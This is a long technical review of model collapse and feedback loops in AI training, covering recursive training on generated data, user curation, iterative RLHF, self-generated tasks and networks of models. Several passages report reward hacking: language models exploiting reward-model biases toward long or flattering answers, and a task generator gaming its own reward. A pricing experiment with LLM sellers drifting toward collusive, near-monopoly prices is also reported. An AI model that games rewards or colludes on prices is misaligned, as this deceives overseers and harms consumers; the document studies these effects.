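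In text, rare words disappear first. A word that a model writes once in 10,000 words has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 30,000. If it is absent, a model that only counts the words in that sample can never write it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured this loss with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Le trained the first model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later model on a text of the same length written by the previous one. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20% as many of the rarer words as the original. A formula from population genetics for how gene variants disappear by chance from a small population predicted the decline to within 3 percentage points, without being fitted to the data.

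When Le made 10% of each training text fresh, 49% of the rarer words remained after 12 generations. The fresh text alone would have supplied only 15%, so copying preserved many words that had arrived in earlier generations.

Besides chance, errors can arise because a model is too simple for its data or because its training misses the best fit, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. If such a fault adds an error e in the same direction every round, the total error settles at e/(1 − λ), which is ten times e when 90% of the data are generated (λ = 0.9). *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a case of this kind in a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. With 10% fresh data in each round, the model's samples spread out further and further as errors accumulated, so a collapsing model can become too varied as well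 as too uniform.

A slow loop also lags behind a changing world, as Lee and Zrnic showed for retraining in general. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. When the facts changed faster, the models were less accurate and gave outdated answers more often.

### Replacing data or keeping them

The best-known early experiments reached opposite verdicts, largely because some discarded old data and others kept them.

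Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size. They measured each generation's perplexity on the original task. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. When later training sets contained no original data, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over several generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each training set kept 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

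The experiment only approximated a test of copying. Shumailov and colleagues generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of drawing words at random, so the training data contained too much text to which the model already assigned high probability. The prompts, however, always came from the original articles, so some human text remained in the process.

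In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) varied the supply of real data. According to Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, some of the training loops used only generated data, some added generated data to a fixed real set, and some brought in new real data every round. Nearly all of them took a fixed amount of data from the latest model and discarded what earlier models had produced. Le credits these experiments with showing that fresh data stop the decline.

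Bertrand and colleagues retrained diffusion models on small photographs and on pictures of faces to test the effect of keeping the original data in every round. Face images deteriorated when the model trained only on its own output, but when half the training images were real, they stayed about as good as with real images alone. Their theorem, however, guarantees stability only if generated data make up less than a third of the total, even for a model that can fit the data perfectly. The slope formula above suggests that the true limit is much higher, at least when samples are plentiful.

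Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old training data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, but this does not affect the comparison.

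Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models only on new stories, but on as many as the accumulated collection held. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of noise, so the squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first fit. If data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total is at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error of the first fit.

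| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger generated sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the earlier result, which covered only averages, by proving that in linear regression, with probability 1, the error diverges under replacement and stays bounded under accumulation. Accumulation is less reliable outside such simple models. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that the guarantees for accumulation depend on technical conditions.

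Part of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, so an error that levels off at 1.64 times its first value doesn't count. Shumailov and colleagues consider the loss of rare events an early stage of collapse.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) recounts another result, called strong model collapse, that seems to contradict the optimistic theorems. Even a small share of generated data can leave an error that no amount of extra data removes. Hardt's formula gives such an error if the generated data always come from the same flawed model. If that model writes a word 20 percentage points too often and supplies 1% of the data, every model trained on the mixture will write it 0.2 percentage points too often. The error goes away only if the source of the generated data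 also improves, as it does when each new model replaces the last one as the source.

### Pools in which nobody can tell the data apart

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study finite samples and fresh data together. In their setting, a model repeatedly fits a normal distribution to a growing pool of real and generated samples without knowing which are which. They prove that the fit converges to the true distribution if and only if the share of the pool made up of fresh real data each round, summed over all rounds, is infinite. Hardt's condition for the case of unlimited data is the same.

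Any fixed share of fresh data in each new batch meets this condition. A shrinking share may not, and how fast it can shrink depends on whether old data is kept. If every model trains only on the latest batch, a fresh share that falls as 1/√t is enough. It is not enough if equal batches are added to a growing pool, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the pool than the last. With a pool, a share that falls as slowly as 1/ln(t) is still enough.

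Convergence can be too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each new batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, just as it would with real data alone. With 90% generated data, it falls as N^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. With 99%, halving it takes about 10^15 times as much. The exponent is twice Hardt's because the error here is squared.

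If the real samples were labelled, developers could exclude the generated ones. In a pool of a million samples, where 90% to 95% of each new batch was generated, a model fitted to the whole pool was only as accurate as one fitted to about a thousandth of the pool's real samples. A trading firm has a record of its own orders, but developers who collect text from the web have no reliable way to recognise what a model wrote.

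With no fresh data, the squared error of the mean at most doubles. In a simulation that began with 20 real samples and added 10 generated ones per round, the error rose by 74% and then levelled off. Turgeman and Tirer got similar results in a small experiment that retrained a diffusion model on a growing pool of photographs. Image quality stayed better than the first model's with every fixed share of fresh data they tried. Without fresh data, quality never improved, but the damage was limited. However, when generated images made up a large share, quality stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory does not predict.

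### Later tests on larger models

Le repeated the OPT-125m experiment without beam search or human prompts, so the model generated its training text from scratch by random sampling. Over ten generations, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102.

| Fresh share | Perplexity after ten generations | Rarer words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
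| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Perplexity levelled off with fresh data, as the theory predicts. Without fresh data, the models kept far more rare words than the 33% predicted by the formula from population genetics. This is probably because Le, like Shumailov and colleagues, started every generation from an already trained model, which had learned these words from human text and could produce them again. Experiments of this kind may therefore understate the effect on models trained from scratch on generated text.

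An experiment can also exaggerate the speed of collapse if its software reuses the same random numbers. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the 2,100 continuations that passed a quality filter. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. When Liu and Han gave the random-number generator a new seed in each generation, the share was still 95%.

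The software picks each word by a kind of lottery. It draws a random number x for every word in the vocabulary and chooses the word with the highest ratio of probability to x. With a single seed for the whole batch, every text gets the same draws, so a word with a small x wins in many texts at once. If p is the word's probability, it appears at that position in a share of the texts equal to

exp(−x · (1 − p)/p)

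A word with p = 5% and a lucky draw of x = 0.1 appears in 15% of the texts. If the next model learns that share and the software repeats the same draw, the word appears in 57% of the texts, and a generation later in 93%. Each round reinforces a bias that began by chance. The slope here is well above 1 because the texts are no longer independent samples from the model. It is still positive, since a higher p always produces a higher share, so even this fault drives the model further in one direction instead of making it oscillate.

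Giving every text its own seed kept the share of unique sequences at 98% or more in all seven models that had lost their variety. The remaining decline was usually slow: in five of the eight models, perplexity rose by between a third and about 100% over three generations, which fits the theory of gradually accumulating errors. The other three became incoherent, and one of them produced mostly strings of brackets and punctuation. Their texts still differed from one another, so counting unique sequences did not reveal the problem. Most of these runs used one starting seed, and nobody yet knows whether the three failures depend on the training recipe.

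Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a larger published experiment by Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B. In the data Kazdan and colleagues released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. This repetition makes the results at that scale harder to interpret, but it does not refute the experiment's conclusions, since Liu and Han did not rerun it.

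Tests with far more data cover only a single round. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Another model produced some of the training text, either by rewriting web pages or by composing textbooks. Models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as those trained on the original web text. When the training set was large, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, closer to what theories of collapse predict. The content of a rewritten page still comes from a human author, while a textbook composed from a few keywords or an outline gets much more of its content from the model.

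*BeyondWeb* (2025) also rewrites text, aiming to produce training sets of trillions of tokens, and tests the method on models of up to 8 billion parameters. *It's All Training* (2026) uses no web text directly. Its largest model, with 13 billion parameters and about 1 billion active per token, trained entirely on text that other models had generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. A 600-million-parameter version scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than models of the same design trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents. In Hardt's terms, the generated share was 100%, but the loop was not closed, because the facts came from the articles and an earlier, stronger model helped turn them into lessons. None of these large studies used the finished model to write training data for another generation.

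## Training loops with selection, reward or reacting users

Developers usually train a model on only some of what earlier models wrote. Users keep some outputs and ignore others, reward models score them, and programs check whether answers are right. A learner in such a loop maximises a score on data it helped produce, so it resembles the backtesting trader more closely than a model that only copies does.

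| Part of the loop | Backtesting trader | Model trained on selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | look-back window or position size | the weights, which determine how likely each output is |
| Data | prices that formed while the parameter was in use | outputs that people or programs kept |
| Score | backtest profit | preference, reward or correctness |
| Who reacts | other traders, after every order | users, often slowly, or nobody |
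| Sign of feedback | negative when trades use up a gain, positive when they inflate it | positive under selection, negative when people's responses undo a prediction |
| Fresh information | news and other traders' orders | human data, outside checks, new tasks |

The analogy between the trader and the model is weakest in how their data react to them. A market reacts to each trade, but an essay from 2015 stays the same whichever model a company deploys. A price pattern also becomes less profitable with every extra share the trader buys, whereas a picture that people like does not usually lose its appeal just because a model produces it more often. If the appeal stays fixed, the negative feedback that causes the trader's swings is missing.

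### Keeping the preferred output

The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if generative models are trained on user-picked outputs for many rounds. In the paper's model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's probability of being picked proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next generative model learns to reproduce the picked outputs.

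Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, A and B, users see two at a time, and they prefer A to B 60% of the time. If A makes up a share p of the output, both pictures are A with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of A in the next round is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) · 0.6 = p + 0.2 · p(1 − p)

Starting from 10%, A's share of the output passes 50% after 12 rounds and 90% after 22. It keeps approaching 100%, even though users who see one of each still pick B 40% of the time. The share cannot overshoot because the slope of this map stays positive, falling from 1.2 at p = 0 to 0.8 at p = 1.

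When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is also the solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises a model's reward but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In this comparison, t rounds of selection correspond to a penalty weight of 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round.

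For any K of at least 2, they prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward available. The rise can stop only when all outputs have the same reward. A fixed reward also rules out cycles, because selection never reduces the share of the outputs with the highest reward.

In their experiment, an image generator produced 50,000 small pictures from ten classes, such as cats and ships, in each round and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes became dominant within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the shares of the classes still became more unequal. The confidence score was not designed to favour any class, but it was higher for some classes than for others.

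### Real data and changing tastes

Including real data in each training set prevents a complete takeover, but it no longer returns the model to the real proportions, although it would under plain copying. In the example with two kinds of picture, suppose 10% of real pictures are A. A then settles at 12% if half of each training set is real, and at 55% if only a tenth is.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data if there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) generated samples for each real one, where K is the number of samples a user chooses from. For users who choose among four pictures, the proof applies only when less than a quarter of the training data is generated. When a third was generated in their experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the reward rose and then levelled off. Real data protect less well against sabotage. In *Self-Consuming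 Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from people who deliberately picked the wrong pictures.

Users' tastes may also change as they get used to what a model produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences move a small fraction of the way towards the model's average output in each round, which creates positive feedback. They prove that without real data, any output with a large enough head start takes over, and that with enough real data there is a single resting point.

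They tested this with the same ten picture classes. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real pictures, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. The experiment is better evidence about selection than about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way in each round. At least 82% of the weight was still on the original preference after 20 rounds, so fixed preferences would have produced much the same result.

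With choices as sharp as those in the experiment, the theorem guarantees a single resting point only if less than about one ten-billionth of the training data is generated, while the runs that stayed balanced used 10% generated data. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

A developer can need less real data by choosing it carefully. The same researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least an 8% share of the output, and assumed that real pictures of these classes were expensive. Real data divided equally among all classes missed this target when it made up half the training data, but met it at 80%. A mix designed to meet the target did so with 33% real data and cost a third less than the equal mix at 80%.

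### A checker outside the loop

Selection can also bring in new information. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study generated answers that pass through a checker before training. Suppose a share e of the answers is wrong, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after the check if (1 − e)φ is greater than eψ, which means

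e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, a simple classifier ends up perfect if the share of wrong answers in the data, before any filtering, is below a certain limit, and always wrong if it is above. Without a checker, the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

They also trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its direct answers were accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%.

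A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 correct ones. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model still beat the original when the checker let through about half of the wrong answers. The formula put the limit at only a quarter. The real limit was probably higher because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same.

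A stronger model is not necessarily better at selecting training data. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on its own news summaries, selecting them with a stronger summariser based on Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better. These tests covered one round of retraining. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models with 7 billion parameters on their own output for ten generations. Without filtering, the models' language first became more compositional (it built complex expressions more regularly from simpler parts) and then less so. Filtering by success at a task sustained the improvement, but random filtering did not.

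A matrix has the same eigenvalues however often a model calculates them, so the check stays valid as the model changes. A trader has no such check, because a window's profit depends on which window is in use.

### Reward models that learn from the model they score

In RLHF, a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Developers often retrain the reward model on judgements of the language model's latest answers. The language model's answers then affect its future scores, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed, so the language model is an impact-blind learner.

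Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the missing term. If the language model accounted for its effect on the reward model, it would maximise

r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

where r is the current reward for answer y to prompt x. The vector I describes how giving that answer more weight in retraining would shift the reward model's parameters, and ḡ is the direction of shift that raises the average reward fastest. Their product therefore estimates how producing the answer changes later rewards. It plays the same role as the response term in the performative gradient, which a backtest also leaves out. In the approximation that Gauthier and colleagues use, the correction lowers the score of answers that the reward model overrates.

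The first test was a simulation with ten adjustable numbers and a known best setting. Standard training moved towards the best setting and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Standard training was most likely to fail this way when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences, so misspecification matters here as it did for the airline manager.

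They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds, with a fixed copy of the same model standing in for human judges. In each round the model wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Another language model compared the results on 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the corrected version won 63% of the comparisons with standard training. But the correction used the stand-in judge while choosing answers and standard training could not, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information. A version without this access won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties).

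In principle, this loop could cycle like the trader's, because exploiting an error would remove it for a while, just as trading on a price pattern does. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. The language model writes more of them, judges mark them down, and the retrained reward model stops overrating them. Training then pushes the language model towards flattery, which the reward model also overrates. If the reward model learns only from recent judgements, it may forget the correction for long answers while it learns the one for flattery, and the language model can return to long answers. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a reward model that did forget old data, but they describe a drift away from the best setting, not a cycle.

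### Training on self-made tasks and rewards

Some language models generate their own problems or judge their own answers, then learn from the results over many rounds. Studies of these loops mostly report improvement followed by a plateau or a decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes one study that attributes the plateau in long runs to the problem generator, which learned to exploit its own reward. In another study it describes, the rule for choosing which generated tasks to train on affected stability more than the design of the reward did. Lin (2026) found that when a model learned to write code by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose and then collapsed, and that stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

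A rising score can hide such a decline. According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a growing number of studies report that other abilities get worse while the trained one still improves. The paper cites a 2025 case in which models rewarded for agreeing with their own answers eventually gave the same stock reply to every question. Perfect agreement is a stable point for that reward, even though the answers are useless.

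A rise followed by a collapse is a cycle only if the model recovers and the sequence repeats. None of these results shows a recovery under continued training.

### When people undo a prediction

People's reactions can make the feedback slope negative, as in Kehrenberg and colleagues' example of the navigation app. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. The app aims to send 500 drivers to each road, but sends 60 fewer than that for every minute the road was slower than the other the day before. One extra car on a road widens the difference in travel time by 0.02 minutes, so the app sends 1.2 fewer drivers there the next day, which is a slope of −1.2. If 600 drivers start on one road, that road gets 380, 644 and 327 drivers over the next three days, and the swings grow. If the app moved only 25 drivers per minute, the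 slope would be −0.5 and the split would settle.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such loops self-negating and gives the example of hospital readmissions. When a model predicts that a discharged patient is likely to return, the hospital arranges follow-up care, which may prevent the return. Suppose that 30% of a group return without follow-up and 10% with it, and that the hospital provides follow-up whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. A model refitted each year to the previous year's patients predicts 30%, then 10%, then 30% again, so the hospital provides follow-up one year and withdraws it the next.

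Recording who received follow-up would break this cycle, because the model could then estimate the risk without follow-up, much as a trader can estimate their own price impact. This estimate requires some data on patients who did not receive follow-up.

The direction of the effect depends on what people do with the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission model with one that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts that a patient will die, the prediction can cause the death, and the next model learns from a record that appears to confirm the prediction.

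The traffic and hospital cases illustrate how such a loop could work. The figures above are invented, and real drivers and doctors also use their own judgement.

### Models that learn from one another

A model may also train on text or images that other models produced. Wei and colleagues prove that a network of such models settles near a resting point if errors shrink overall as they pass from model to model. The group of models that amplifies errors most can make the whole network unstable.

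Sharing data also makes models more alike. Suppose four models have different real data, and each trains half on its own data and half on an equal mixture of all four models' output. Each model is then half as far from the group average as it would be with real data alone, so the variance between models falls to a quarter.

Wei and colleagues tested networks of four image generators and found that image quality fell as the share of generated training data rose. When the models had different real data, denser links between them generally made their output more similar. Isolated models, which trained only on their own output and real data, were an exception because their deterioration could also increase the differences between them.

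A network of models can produce what looks like a cycle even if every model only copies. Suppose three models form a ring, and each takes 90% of its training data from the previous one. If one model writes a word 10 percentage points too often, the error passes to the next model and returns after three rounds as 7.3 points. In any single model, the error would disappear and come back smaller each time.

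Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, add selection by users to a pair of models. They prove that the pair settles if it has enough real data. They also show that selecting better outputs for one model can lower the rewards of both, because the other model's reaction feeds back into the first.

Their example has one model that writes captions and another that draws pictures from them. Users favour a change that would improve the captions, but the resting point moves in the opposite direction. The paper does not discuss the fact that, with the example's numbers, each pass through both models multiplies the distance from the resting point by −1.64 in one direction. Repeated training would therefore produce growing swings and never reach the resting point the example calculates. This is the same kind of instability as the trader's, but it occurs in a pair of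 equations with chosen coefficients, not in trained models.

The backfire also occurred in a simulation with 24 parameters per model. When the two models were strongly linked, more selection for one improved that model but lowered the other's reward. With a weak link, both improved. In experiments with image generators and a 500-million-parameter language model, Zhang and colleagues also report that more selection did not always help.

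### Market agents that rewrite their own instructions

The closest match to the trader is a language model that sets prices and learns from the market's response. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, simulated markets with two sellers, both run by GPT-5.2. Each seller saw its own sales, costs and profits, but only its rival's prices. After 30 periods in each of four markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the sellers' shared strategic advice. Tian repeated this three times. The advice is the parameter here, and it helped produce the records used to revise it.

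The sellers charged more than the competitive price from the start. With the rewritten advice, their prices became steadier and their individual profits moved closer to monopoly levels, but their total profit did not change significantly. Prices also became steadier in four markets that were not used in the rewriting. The advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival, avoid equal prices and stop testing higher prices after a few weak results. Tian had forbidden the rewriting model to use the advice for secret messages, and the sellers could not communicate directly.

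The loop therefore became calmer instead of cycling, but the evidence is limited. Three rewrites are too few to show that the advice had settled, and it was still changing in the last one. The improvement in individual profits was significant only in the third round (p = 0.03), which is modest evidence from four markets. The design also favoured cooperation, because both sellers received the same advice, written to raise their combined profit. Having two firms rewrite their instructions separately, each for its own profit, would better test whether learners who respond to each other settle.

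### What researchers have observed in use

None of these studies shows a deployed model whose parameters cycled the way the trader's window did. The results on selection and networks are theorems and laboratory experiments, and the examples of oscillation are calculations.

Evidence from real use covers only parts of the loop. JourneyDB shows that users' choices enter datasets on which developers can train. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, so a model can influence the people who later judge its output. Neither JourneyDB nor these experiments cover the same model through several rounds of deployment and retraining.

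To detect a cycle, a company would have to retrain a model repeatedly in the same way and record how each version affected the next training set. If it changed the model's design or data sources between versions, a return to earlier behaviour could have many other causes. Cycles would be easier to detect in a navigation or pricing service that refits its model every day than in a language model with a few major versions a year.
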